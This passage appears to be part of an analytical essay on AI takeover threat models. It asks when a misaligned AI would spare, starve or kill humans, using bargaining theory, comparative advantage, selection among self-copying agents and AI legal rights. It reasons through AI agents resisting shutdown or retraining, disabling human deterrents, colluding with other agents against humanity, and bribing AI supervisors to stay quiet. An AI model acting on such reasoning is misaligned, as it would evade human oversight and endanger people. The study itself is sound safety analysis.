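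The reward could come from other powerful beings. The agent might expect to meet an alien civilisation that would reward it for keeping humans alive. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation built to test how it treats its creators. If it would lose everything by failing the test, a probability above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that it is in such a simulation would justify leaving the gap in the Dyson sphere. However, an agent that acts on such small probabilities also has to consider simulations that reward the opposite behaviour, and the two possibilities cancel out if it considers them equally likely.

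Sparing humans would hinder an AI mainly by delaying its industrial expansion. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow this expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A delay reduces the resources the AI can eventually obtain, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. If galaxies disappeared at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose the AI one part in 120 billion of them, which fits Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth.

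Greenblatt also distinguishes between more and less generous ways of sparing humans. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most resources, though still probably less than a billionth of what the agent has. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would use less, and storing their minds as software might take about a trillionth. An agent with very little concern for humans might therefore choose an option that few of them would accept.

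### What slight concern would achieve

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but doubts that this would save actual humans. People who want to preserve nature might still change it greatly, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise replace it with an improved version. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page from the book's website, argues that most slightly human-like preferences would not lead to even a slightly nice future for humanity. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many other reasons for acting that way.

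Soares and Christiano also disagree about what can be learned from humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. Humans show some kindness to creatures with no power over them, and Christiano takes this as evidence that kindness is not extremely rare among intelligent minds. He finds it striking that anyone would be confident that AI systems will have a million times less. Soares doubts that humans are kind in the required sense. He thinks that if humans could grant the wishes of a young alien species, they would probably teach it friendship and change what it wished for.

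How much an AI cares about humans also matters. A reader who replied to Greenblatt saw at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care at all, and imagined one that did. This AI loses 1 unit of utility for each human it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself, so it would never give humans a star. But it would lose 8 billion units by killing all 8 billion people, as much as it gains from using 8 million stars. The reader concluded that it would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but give them nothing more.

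That conclusion depends on how many stars the agent loses by waiting. If 10²¹ stars are within reach and a month's delay loses it one part in 120 billion of them, it loses about 8 billion stars. That is a thousand times as many as it would give up to save everyone, so it would refuse to wait. If fewer than about 10¹⁸ stars were within reach, it would wait the month.

For this agent, abundance has the opposite effect to the one Tipler expected. The agent values human lives at a fixed number of stars, but it loses a fixed share of all stars with a month's delay, so a larger universe makes humans less safe. The result would reverse for an agent whose goals a few galaxies could satisfy, because it wouldn't need the stars it lost by waiting. A loss of one billionth is therefore small only for an agent whose concern for humans is also a fixed share of everything it values, or one that has little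 use for the last billionth.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared about them or because it might be rewarded. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves a roughly 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. After adding other dangers, including deaths during the takeover itself, he expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI takes over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative.

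### The early months

The Earth is worth much more to an agent at the start of its expansion than later. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that plants and other living things hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre of land, roughly ten days' worth of sunlight. Over all the world's land, that comes to about 1.5 × 10²² joules. A Dyson sphere would collect that in 40 millionths of a second, but for an agent that still depended on the Earth, it would equal about 25 years of the world economy's current energy use.

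Leaving the Earth takes resources too. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square metre in six days. The first launchers and solar panels have to be made from the Earth's metal. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe humanity as at "ground zero". Even an agent satisfied with a few solar systems might make the Earth uninhabitable, because extracting the Earth's resources is the most direct way to reach those systems.

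How much this head start is worth depends on growth. Suppose the agent's industry doubles every d months, and using the Earth freely lets it begin with k times as much equipment. It then reaches any given size earlier by:

time saved = d × log₂(k)

If industry doubles every month and the agent starts with eight times as much equipment, it saves three months. Under the steady loss of galaxies assumed above, a three-month delay would reduce its final resources by one part in 40 billion. A patient agent with no rivals would therefore give up this head start even if it cared very little about humans.

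An impatient agent loses far more from delay. If it values each year's utility at 90% of the previous year's, it loses nearly 1% of the value to a month's delay, about a billion times as much as the patient agent loses. Greenblatt observes that impatience also gives an agent less reason to seize power, since much of what it values could be gone before it succeeds, and more reason to accept an early deal with humans.

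An agent that spares humans gives up even more if it is racing another agent. Suppose two agents both double their industry every month until they have divided up everything within reach. If they start equal, each gets half. If one strips the Earth and starts with eight times as much equipment as the other, it ends up with eight-ninths and the other gets one-ninth. So an agent might lose most of its share by sparing humans, even if AI systems as a group would lose almost nothing. Christiano considers this kind of conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

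Heat could kill people before a shortage of energy did. Christiano regards the by-products of rapid industrialisation as a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. Humans now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. If energy use on Earth doubled every month, after about 13 months it would heat the planet as much as the Sun does. By then the agent would have good reason to move its industry into space, as Tipler expects, but people could die first, because electronics can tolerate climates that people can't.

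Endless energy would make this problem worse. The Earth can lose only so much heat at any given temperature, so agents and humans would compete for its capacity for cooling. Agents that drew unlimited power on the Earth's surface would make the climate too hot for humans. Humans would be safe from this only if the agents could also release the heat somewhere else.

### Humans as a threat

Even an agent with no use for the Earth might have a reason to harm the people on it. Soares points out that after building one superintelligent AI, humanity could build another that might be able to challenge the first. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill humans than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this. The "meddling humans" that Cohen and his co-authors mention in The Conversation are a threat of this kind.

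Shulman replies that guarding humans would also take few resources. Several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with a human body, and the agent would already have the technology for its own security. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He makes an exception for weaker AI systems, which might kill many people during a takeover because they had no other reliable way to prevent resistance.

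In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin argues that people would become a threat to an agent once it began taking their resources. Replying to Greenblatt, he says that humans would not passively let industry kill them. If they saw that the oceans were going to boil, they would fight desperately, and either they would defeat the AI before it became too powerful or it would exterminate them to end the resistance. He therefore thinks it unlikely that about half of humanity would die and the rest survive. He compares such outcomes to fatal airliner accidents, only a small minority of which kill an intermediate proportion of those on board.

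Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over, while Greenblatt expects 50%. Levin also doubts that the AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies. He says that when present-day models defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona, and that a more powerful system might kill people even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. If so, the fact that sparing humans would take few resources would protect them less. Levin's argument about resistance is weaker if the AI is so powerful that human resistance would not inconvenience it.

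Unlimited resources would remove some of these reasons for harm but not others. The table covers the case where every resource is unlimited, including space and cooling.

| Why an agent might harm humans | With unlimited resources |
|---|---|
| It wants their energy, land or atoms | No longer a reason |
| Its industry overheats the Earth | No longer happens |
| They might build a rival that wants the same resources | No longer a reason |
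| They might build a rival that wants to undo its work | Still a reason |
| They might switch it off or change its goals | Still a reason |

An agent that wants one car to stay red gains nothing from the resources of a second solar system if the agent's owners can still reprogram it to prefer blue.

Plentiful resources would still affect how an agent dealt with such threats. The agent could have as many guards as it wanted, or build a copy of itself far from anyone who might interfere. But humans would also have unlimited resources, including all the computing power they needed to build a rival. Agents and humans could therefore become more dangerous to each other even though neither wanted anything the other had.

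If resources were free, an agent's choice between guarding humans and killing them would depend on which was safer for it. Cohen's agent, for example, hopes for a million years of reward. Suppose that guarding humans leaves a one-in-a-billion chance that they will end its reward, and that killing them would reduce this to one in ten billion. If the agent would lose all its reward in a failure, killing them gains it about eight hours of expected reward. It would therefore kill them unless it valued their survival at more than that. But if the attack had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent, it would reduce expected reward by a year, and even an agent indifferent to human survival would guard them instead.

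## When limited resources lead to conflict and when to trade

Cohen expects finite resources to lead to "unavoidable competition", but competition can mean anything from bidding at an auction to fighting a war. A limited supply of energy would lead to war between humans and an AI agent only if several other things also happened, and any of them might not.

Scarcity doesn't always make parties rivals. Two villages on the same stretch of river may lack the stone for a flood wall as tall as they want, but they don't compete for the stone, because one wall protects both. Rivalry isn't always zero-sum either. If two farmers share a well, neither can use a bucket of water that the other has drawn, but both lose if they fight and foul the well. And zero-sum interests don't always lead to violence. Chess is zero-sum, but a losing player rarely hits the opponent, because a fight would leave both worse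 off.

An agent with all the energy it wants might still attack people who could switch it off, so violence doesn't require scarcity. But when an agent wants something that humans have, it can buy it, bargain for it or take it. Its choice depends on what it would gain and lose by each.

### Why a stronger agent might trade

J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because they would gain from trade. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, just as gathering resources is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that both arguments hold only while the AI system is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

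A standard result in economics is that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making machine parts or doing calculations.

| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per hour | 100 | 1 |
| Calculations per hour | 1,000 | 2 |
| Calculations given up to make one part | 10 | 2 |

The human is a hundred times slower than the AI at making parts but gives up only 2 calculations to make one, while the AI gives up 10. Economists call this a comparative advantage. If the AI trades 5 calculations for a part, it saves 5, and the human gets 5 calculations for an hour's work instead of 2. Any exchange rate between 2 and 10 calculations per part leaves both better off.

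Salib and Goldstein (2026) give a more familiar example in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Alice, a lawyer, bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty, an accountant who works more slowly than she does, $300 to do them. The economist Noah Smith used similar reasoning in 2024 to argue that human labour will stay valuable however capable AI becomes.

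Salib and Goldstein point out that Alice is short of time, whereas an AI can copy itself and is more likely to lack the chips or energy to run the copies. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own computers better than any human, but that would divert computing power from the search. So it might hire people to look after the machines and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

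Trade of this kind depends on scarcity. If the AI could do unlimited calculations and make unlimited parts at the same time, making a part would not reduce the number of calculations it could do, so it would have no reason to buy one. Unlimited resources would therefore remove both a reason for the AI to cooperate with humans and its reason to take what they have.

### When taking beats trading

The human in the example needs energy to live. Suppose the AI could use that energy to do 50 more calculations an hour. Trading with the human gains it 5 an hour. If it took the energy instead, it would gain 50 and lose the 5 from trade, so it would be 45 better off. In general, it does better by taking if:

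e − g > k

Here e is the value of the human's energy to the AI, g is the AI's gain from trade and k is what the AI loses by taking the energy, all in calculations per hour. In this case, the AI should trade only if it would lose more than 45 calculations an hour by taking the energy. Bargaining harder would make little difference, because the AI would gain only 8 calculations an hour even at the lowest price the human would accept.

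A one-off loss has to be much larger to deter the AI. If the AI expects to use the energy for 1,000 hours, a single attack is worthwhile unless the AI loses more than 45,000 calculations by attacking. The further ahead the AI plans, the more calculations it will give up for an attack.

Comparative advantage doesn't disappear as the AI improves, as Salib and Goldstein emphasise, but it may matter less. Suppose the AI learns to make ten times as many parts or do ten times as many calculations with the same energy. Making a part still means giving up 10 calculations, so trading 5 calculations for one still saves 5. But the energy that keeps the human alive would now give the AI 500 extra calculations instead of 50.

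Humans could also starve without any violence. If energy sells for what it is worth to the AI, the human needs 50 calculations an hour to buy enough to live on. The AI will never pay more than 10 calculations for a part, which buys a fifth of the energy the human needs. Comparative advantage guarantees that the human can earn something, but not necessarily enough to survive. As long as the AI respected property, a person who owned a solar farm would be safe, but someone with only their labour to sell would not.

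The outcome depends on which resource is scarce. If the AI had plenty of energy but too few chips, it couldn't use the human's energy to do extra calculations, so e would be zero and trade would be better. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that trade could last a very long time if the AI is short of something that humans hardly need. They accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark".

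But a shortage of chips might not last. An AI that can make chips from energy and matter will keep making them until something else runs short, and humans need both energy and matter. Competition over energy, Cohen's example, is therefore the hardest case for trade, and quite possibly the one that matters in the long run.

### Why rational parties fight

Even when an AI agent would gain more by taking resources than by trading for them, war need not follow, because humans could give up part of what they have to avoid it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states ever fight when war is costly and both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to its likely result.

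Suppose two parties dispute something worth 1 in total. Party A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. The war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. The war is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If x is A's share under a peaceful settlement, both prefer peace whenever:

p − a < x < p + b

Since a and b are both positive, this range is never empty. In Fearon's example, two people can agree to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both would rather accept any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31.

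Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of defeating humanity and winning all the disputed resources, but would lose the equivalent of 2% of them by fighting. War is then worth 97% of the resources to the AI, so it will accept any peace worth at least that much. Humans could keep up to 3% of the resources, even though they would almost certainly lose a war.

How much 3% would matter to humans depends on how much there is to divide. If the dispute is over the Sun's total output, 3% is about 67 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it is over the energy humanity now uses, 3% is about 6 × 10¹¹ watts, which is less than human bodies alone require.

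In the second case, there may be no bargain to make. Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so each prefers getting half for certain to an even chance of getting everything or nothing. That assumption fails for people who need 4% to survive. They would die with 3%, so they would rather fight for a 1% chance of winning. The AI won't offer 4%, because that would leave it with 96%, and war is worth 97% to it. In this model, scarcity leads to war when the stronger side won't give up as much as the weaker side needs to survive.

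Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what the parties are fighting over, so abundance can make peace more likely. If an agent already had the rest of the solar system, a war for the Earth would gain it less than a billionth of the Sun's output. If that war carried even a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the agent would do better to leave the Earth alone.

Humans could also deliberately increase what the AI would lose in a war. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI wanted if it seized power. If this raised the AI's loss from war from 0.02 to 0.2, the AI would accept a peace that left humans with 21%. But the AI would also have a reason to disable the system before attacking.

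Wars happen anyway, and Fearon gives two main explanations. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't know, and has reasons to mislead. If both people in the $100 example are sure they will win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split can satisfy them both. They can't always resolve this by showing their strength. Fearon describes how Japan could not convince Russia of its strength in 1904, partly because explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Similarly, an AI that proved it could shut down a power grid would help engineers protect the grid.

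Fearon's other explanation is that one side can't be trusted to keep an agreement. He considers two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. A large advantage to striking first creates the same problem between states. Suppose an AI would have a 60% chance of winning if it attacked first and a 20% chance if humans did, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of the disputed resources. To deter both sides from attacking, a settlement would have to give the AI at least 50% of the resources and humans at least 70%, which is impossible because the total exceeds 100%.

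Fearon is less convinced that some disputed issues can't be divided. Two parties who disagree about the colour of a single car could alternate between colours, or one could pay the other to give way. Payment wouldn't work if resources were unlimited, because money is worthless to someone who already has everything they could buy.

### How a growing power gap undermines promises

A peace that both sides want can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Fearon's model of this problem applies to an AI that is weak now but will soon be powerful.

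Suppose each year brings resources worth 1, and both sides value each year's resources at 90% of the previous year's. The resources from all years are then worth 10 in total. The AI would have a 10% chance of winning a war this year, but a 90% chance in any later year. Fighting a war reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner gets all the resources from then on. The table shows what three outcomes are worth to each side.

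| Outcome | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 8 | 0 |
| Humans get 90% every year, for good | 9 | 1 |
| Humans get everything this year and nothing afterwards | 1 | 9 |

Both sides prefer the permanent 90% split to war, but the AI can't credibly promise it. From next year, war will be worth nothing to humans (a 10% chance of 10, minus the 1 they lose by fighting), so the AI will be able to demand everything. The most it can offer now is all of this year's resources, which are worth only 1. Humans therefore do better by attacking while they are still likely to win.

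In general, Fearon finds that the side in decline attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, b is the cost of war to the declining side, and δ is the value of next year relative to this year. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.71 and the right-hand side is 0.01. The declining side doesn't need to expect an attack, and neither side has to misunderstand the other. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

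Giving the rising side what it wants can make the problem worse. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Similarly, if humans give an AI a data centre to keep the peace, the AI can use it to become stronger and then demand another. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down in several apparently different cases, including first-strike advantages and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power.

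The rising side may therefore want to limit its own growth. Fearon notes that a state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some sources of its new strength. An AI in this position might let humans keep control of the factories that make its chips. This would work only if the AI could not easily seize those factories or build others.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that the law could reduce the risk of war between AI systems and humans by giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their argument concerns systems with roughly human-level abilities, which might defeat humanity but would risk a great deal by trying. Under current law, such a system would belong to a company, which would have reason to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differed from the company's. That gives the system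 reason to resist, which in turn gives humans reason to act first.

The table shows the modelled payoffs in this situation, first to AI systems and then to humans. For humans, "attack" includes switching off the systems or changing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

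Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Laws that threaten to punish AI systems wouldn't help, because the systems already expect humans to switch them off.

A right not to be switched off could keep AI systems from rebelling, but this depends heavily on the payoffs. Humans could still make the systems work for them, but would have to treat them better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, systems that obey get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The systems will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans will choose this arrangement only if they get more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. If a one-sided attack produced 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy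 both, since together they need more than 4,000. The systems would also expect humans to take the right away later, because every improvement for AI systems leaves humans with less.

Humans and AI systems could both gain from trade, and a court could enforce a contract to exchange, for example, computing time for a vaccine. A contract not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because the victim of a successful attack would have no court left to turn to. In the model, each side gains 3 from each trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and they can go on trading. The AI systems would also need property rights to keep what they earned, and protection from people who might damage them.

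Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say that it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future trades together would be worth 3,000, and attacking would still be the better choice. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade for trading to beat attacking. This is less demanding than it sounds, because humans and AI systems might make thousands of trades a day, leaving little time for discounting between them.

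Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Contracts make peace the best outcome for both sides but don't remove the fear of attack. Fearon thinks two states in this position could usually reassure each other by talking, because neither would gain from a surprise attack.

A more serious problem is that the model gives an attacker a single prize of 5,000, while the gains from trade add up over time. A captured power station also produces energy every hour. In the earlier example, the AI gained 5 calculations an hour from trade but could gain 50 by taking the human's energy. Repeating the trade a million times doesn't make it the better option, because the AI could also use the captured energy for a million hours. Contract rights can therefore prevent conflict only while the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking,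 after subtracting its losses from an attack.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that people who profit from each other have less reason to fight. However, the groups studied had broadly similar abilities, and neither could do all the other's work more efficiently.

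The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* also discusses such rights, as an alternative to AI control, which aims to stop untrustworthy systems from gaining autonomy. The disagreement is partly about timing, because rights make a system easier to deter by giving it something to lose, but could make it harder to deter later by letting it acquire computing power.

### Several advanced agents

Having several agents might not reduce the danger in Cohen's forecast of a contest between humans and one agent, because the agents might not keep one another in check. On Hear This Idea, he said he expected two equally advanced agents, neither with a decisive strategic advantage over the other, to cooperate to secure both their rewards and "leave us out of the loop".

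His reason was that most of the energy the agents spent would benefit both. A defence against comets, for example, would protect both agents' rewards, so they could be short of energy without competing for it. But growing food would do nothing for either agent's reward, so humans would compete with both agents for energy.

This argument works best for agents that both want to protect a reward with an upper limit. An agent that makes paperclips and one that makes staples would have no shared use for most of their metal, but they might still agree to divide it. If each had an even chance of winning a war and would use up a tenth of the metal fighting it, both would prefer any split that gave each more than 40%. But if one were growing faster, the other might attack before it fell behind. Cohen does not explain how the agents would overcome this problem, and it could lead to the kind of conflict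 between AI systems that worries Christiano.

Peace between agents wouldn't necessarily protect humans. In Fearon's model, a party's share depends on its chance of winning a conflict and on the damage it could do. Two agents that reached a deal would therefore have little reason to give humans much if humans could neither help nor threaten them.

Cohen also doubted that humans could rely on moderately advanced agents to supervise a much more advanced one. The advanced agent could offer to take over the world and secure maximum reward for all of them if the supervisors kept quiet. Supervisors that were also trying to maximise their long-run reward would have no reason to refuse. In this case, the gains from trade that might keep an AI at peace with humans could instead lead several AI systems to cooperate against them.

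One of the hosts suggested giving a supervisor the goal of thwarting the other agent. Cohen thought the balance between the two would last only until one gained an advantage. For example, if both influenced the world mainly by advising people, one could persuade people that the other was out to get them, and the other would lose most of its influence.

### Whether power is zero-sum

Agents might also fight because each needs power to achieve its goals and one agent's power limits another's. Jacob Stavrianos, supervised by Alex Turner, studied when this happens. He defined an agent's power as the highest reward it could expect given how the other agents behave, averaged over the goals it might have. He then looked at constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total.

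Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example if a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so that the rewards always add up to 1.

| How the two play | Power of the first player | Power of the second player | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The first chooses at random, the second always plays rock | 1 | ½ | 1½ |
| Both choose at random | ½ | ½ | 1 |

If both players in rock-paper-scissors always play rock, either could win every time by switching to paper, so each has a power of 1. A player who chooses at random gives the other nothing to exploit. Stavrianos proved that in any constant-sum game, the players' total power is at least their total reward. The two are equal only when every player is doing the best it can against the others.

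As agents improve, they lose the power that came from their opponents' mistakes. Stavrianos calls this "power-scarcity" and suggests it may explain why agents would fight over resources only once they were sufficiently advanced. But this is a scarcity of opportunities, and it can get worse even if the supply of energy stays the same. The theorem also assumes that one player can gain only if others lose, so it can't show that advanced agents would have opposed interests. Stavrianos suspects that if all players wanted the same thing, each would keep the power it would have if everyone else helped it.

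Christian Tarsney considers the same question in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and leaves it open. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers. If any of them asked for something else, the rest would agree, so each has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could have the power to get their choice only if the others couldn't block it. Tarsney therefore thinks power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

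Both versions of the example have only one pizza, so supply alone doesn't determine whether power is rivalrous. A larger supply would still help the stubborn friends, because each could order their own pizza. It wouldn't help if they were arguing about which film to watch together.

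## How growth and selection can turn plenty into scarcity

An agreement that leaves everyone with enough can fail later if the number of parties keeps growing. Raising a human worker takes about twenty years, but anyone with spare processors can copy an AI agent in minutes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Every copy needs computing power, and copies that can build hardware can supply that power to further copies. The number of agents could then grow exponentially and quickly use up even enormous supplies.

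### How long a surplus lasts

If demand D grows by a fraction g each year and the supply S stays the same, demand reaches supply after:

years = ln(S/D) / ln(1 + g)

The table shows how long humanity's power use, currently 2 × 10¹³ watts, would take to grow to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and then the Sun's whole output.

| Growth in energy use | Years to equal all sunlight reaching the Earth | Years to equal the Sun's whole output |
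|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 460 | 1,540 |
| 10% a year | 95 | 320 |
| Doubling every year | 13 | 44 |

At 10% annual growth, the Sun's whole output lasts only 225 years longer than the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although it is billions of times larger. How long a supply lasts depends on the logarithm of its size, so a supply a thousand times larger lasts just 72 years longer.

Once energy use equalled the Sun's output, the next doubling would take about seven years and require a second Sun, but the nearest other stars are more than four light-years away. After 266 more years, the same growth would require 100 billion Suns, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so no spacecraft could reach most of those stars in time.

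### Why expansion into space can't keep up

After t years, an expansion at the speed of light has reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. The volume of that sphere grows with the cube of time:

volume = (4/3)πt³

Between year 10 and year 100, the volume grows 1,000-fold. Over the same 90 years, demand that doubles every year grows 2⁹⁰-fold, or about 10²⁷-fold.

Slower growth in demand also overtakes supply eventually, because the sphere's volume grows by a smaller percentage each year. It grows 33% in the year after year 10, 3% in the year after year 100 and 0.3% in the year after year 1,000. Suppose demand equals supply in year 10 and then grows by 1% a year. A surplus builds up for centuries, but demand catches up with supply around year 1,500. This assumes that stars are evenly spread. The Milky Way is a flat disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the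 number of stars within reach grows only with the square of time.

Agents whose demand grows exponentially would face scarcity even in an infinite universe, because they could obtain its endless resources only at a limited rate.

### Selection among agents that copy themselves

A population of agents with satiable goals might never need more resources than it has, but a single agent with insatiable goals can be enough to make demand grow.

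Suppose a million agents each use one unit of power, and the supply is 10 million units. All but one are content and never copy themselves. That one and its copies double in number every year.

| Year | Copies of the exception | Share of the population | Share of the supply in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51% | 20% |
| 23 | 8,388,608 | 89% | 94% |
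| 24 | 16,777,216 wanted | – | More than exists |

Four years before the shortage, about four-fifths of the supply is still idle. An accurate survey in year 0 would show that almost all the agents wanted no more resources than they had, but it would not help predict conditions in year 24. The argument therefore requires only that some agents gather resources and copy themselves more than others, and that their descendants resemble them. It does not depend on Omohundro's or Bostrom's premise that most goals give an agent reason to gather resources.

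If power were unlimited, the copying agent's descendants would still become almost the entire population, but the contented agents would lose nothing. Selection leaves some agents without power only when power is finite.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) applies three standard conditions for natural selection to AI: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three without any desire to reproduce, because companies build different agents, base new ones on old ones, and run more copies of those that sell. Hendrycks expects this to favour agents with weaker scruples. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes earn more, and competitors will imitate it.

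In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that unrestrained competition could gradually eliminate every kind of being that people care about, even while it continued to produce complex and intelligent ones.

A small experiment shows selection acting on current models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 language-model agents sold answers to arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers copied the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, altered them, and gave them to a replacement. The population developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. However, the agents didn't copy themselves, and the researchers had designed the market to select among them.

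### The open frontier and the full world

Selection favours different behaviour depending on whether unclaimed resources remain. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who spread from star to star by launching "seeds". He assumed that whoever reaches a star first keeps it, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that selection has had long enough to determine who is at the front.

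Suppose the stars are 10 light-years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and one seed in 100 survives the journey. A patient colony builds for 50 years and launches 1,000 seeds, which start ten new colonies on average. A hasty colony builds for 20 years and launches 100 seeds, which start one on average. The patient lineage multiplies much faster, but it takes 70 years to advance 10 light-years, while the hasty one takes 40. After 2,800 years, the hasty lineage is 700 light-years out and the patient one only 400, so every star ahead of the patient lineage is already taken.

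Hanson shows that a stable frontier must look like the hasty lineage, with each colony's seeds founding only one new colony on average. If a lineage at the front could average more than one, some of its members could give up growth for speed and pull ahead. Colonists at the frontier would devote vast resources to getting ahead. If only one seed in a trillion survived, they would be willing to use as many resources on one seed twice as tough as on a million ordinary ones.

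Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the front would take only what they could use quickly, so an expansion driven by scarcity at its edge could leave large amounts of matter and starlight unused. Hanson admits that slower colonists with other preferences might follow and use the leftovers, a possibility his model mostly leaves out.

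Behind the front, unclaimed stars become rarer. Later generations in the model stay longer at each star, accept poorer ones and use more resources to find those still unclaimed. Once every star has an owner, moving faster no longer helps, and an agent can gain only by getting more out of what it has or by taking what others have. If two lineages each own one star and the first needs half as much energy per copy, it can run twice as many copies, but it keeps that advantage only if it can defend its star.

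If attack is easy, every owner has to match its rivals' weapons and has less left for anything else, but if defence is easy, an owner can stop competing and use its star however it likes. An observer could predict that colonists at Hanson's frontier would hurry without knowing their values, but would need to know the goals of a well-defended star's owner to predict what it would do with the star.

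### Whether selection favours agents that harm humans

Hendrycks argues that selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) provides a counterexample in which self-replicating programs had a finite amount of energy for computing, interacting and reproducing. Strategies that did not destroy other programs emerged and persisted, even when programs had to earn their energy by solving tasks together. Scarcity can therefore favour cooperation among agents that need one another, but this protects humans only if the agents also need humans.

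Lo and Zhao model such a need. AI agents that share the same weights and computers can all fail at once, and humans may prefer to restore the ones that have helped them. A simplified example shows why selection might then favour helping. Suppose the selfish members of a lineage double each year, while those that help humans only maintain their numbers. In every tenth year a failure wipes out the whole lineage, and humans restore only the helpers. If a fraction f of the lineage always helps, it grows over ten years by a factor of:

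(2 − f)⁹ × f

The lineage does best when a fifth of its members help, growing about 40-fold every ten years. With no helpers it dies at the first failure, and if all its members help it never grows.

If the lineage can restore more than about 18% of its members by itself, whether or not they help, it grows fastest with no helpers. Lo and Zhao find a similar threshold in their full model, where selection favours not helping humans above a certain level of autonomy, even if humans always reward the right agents.

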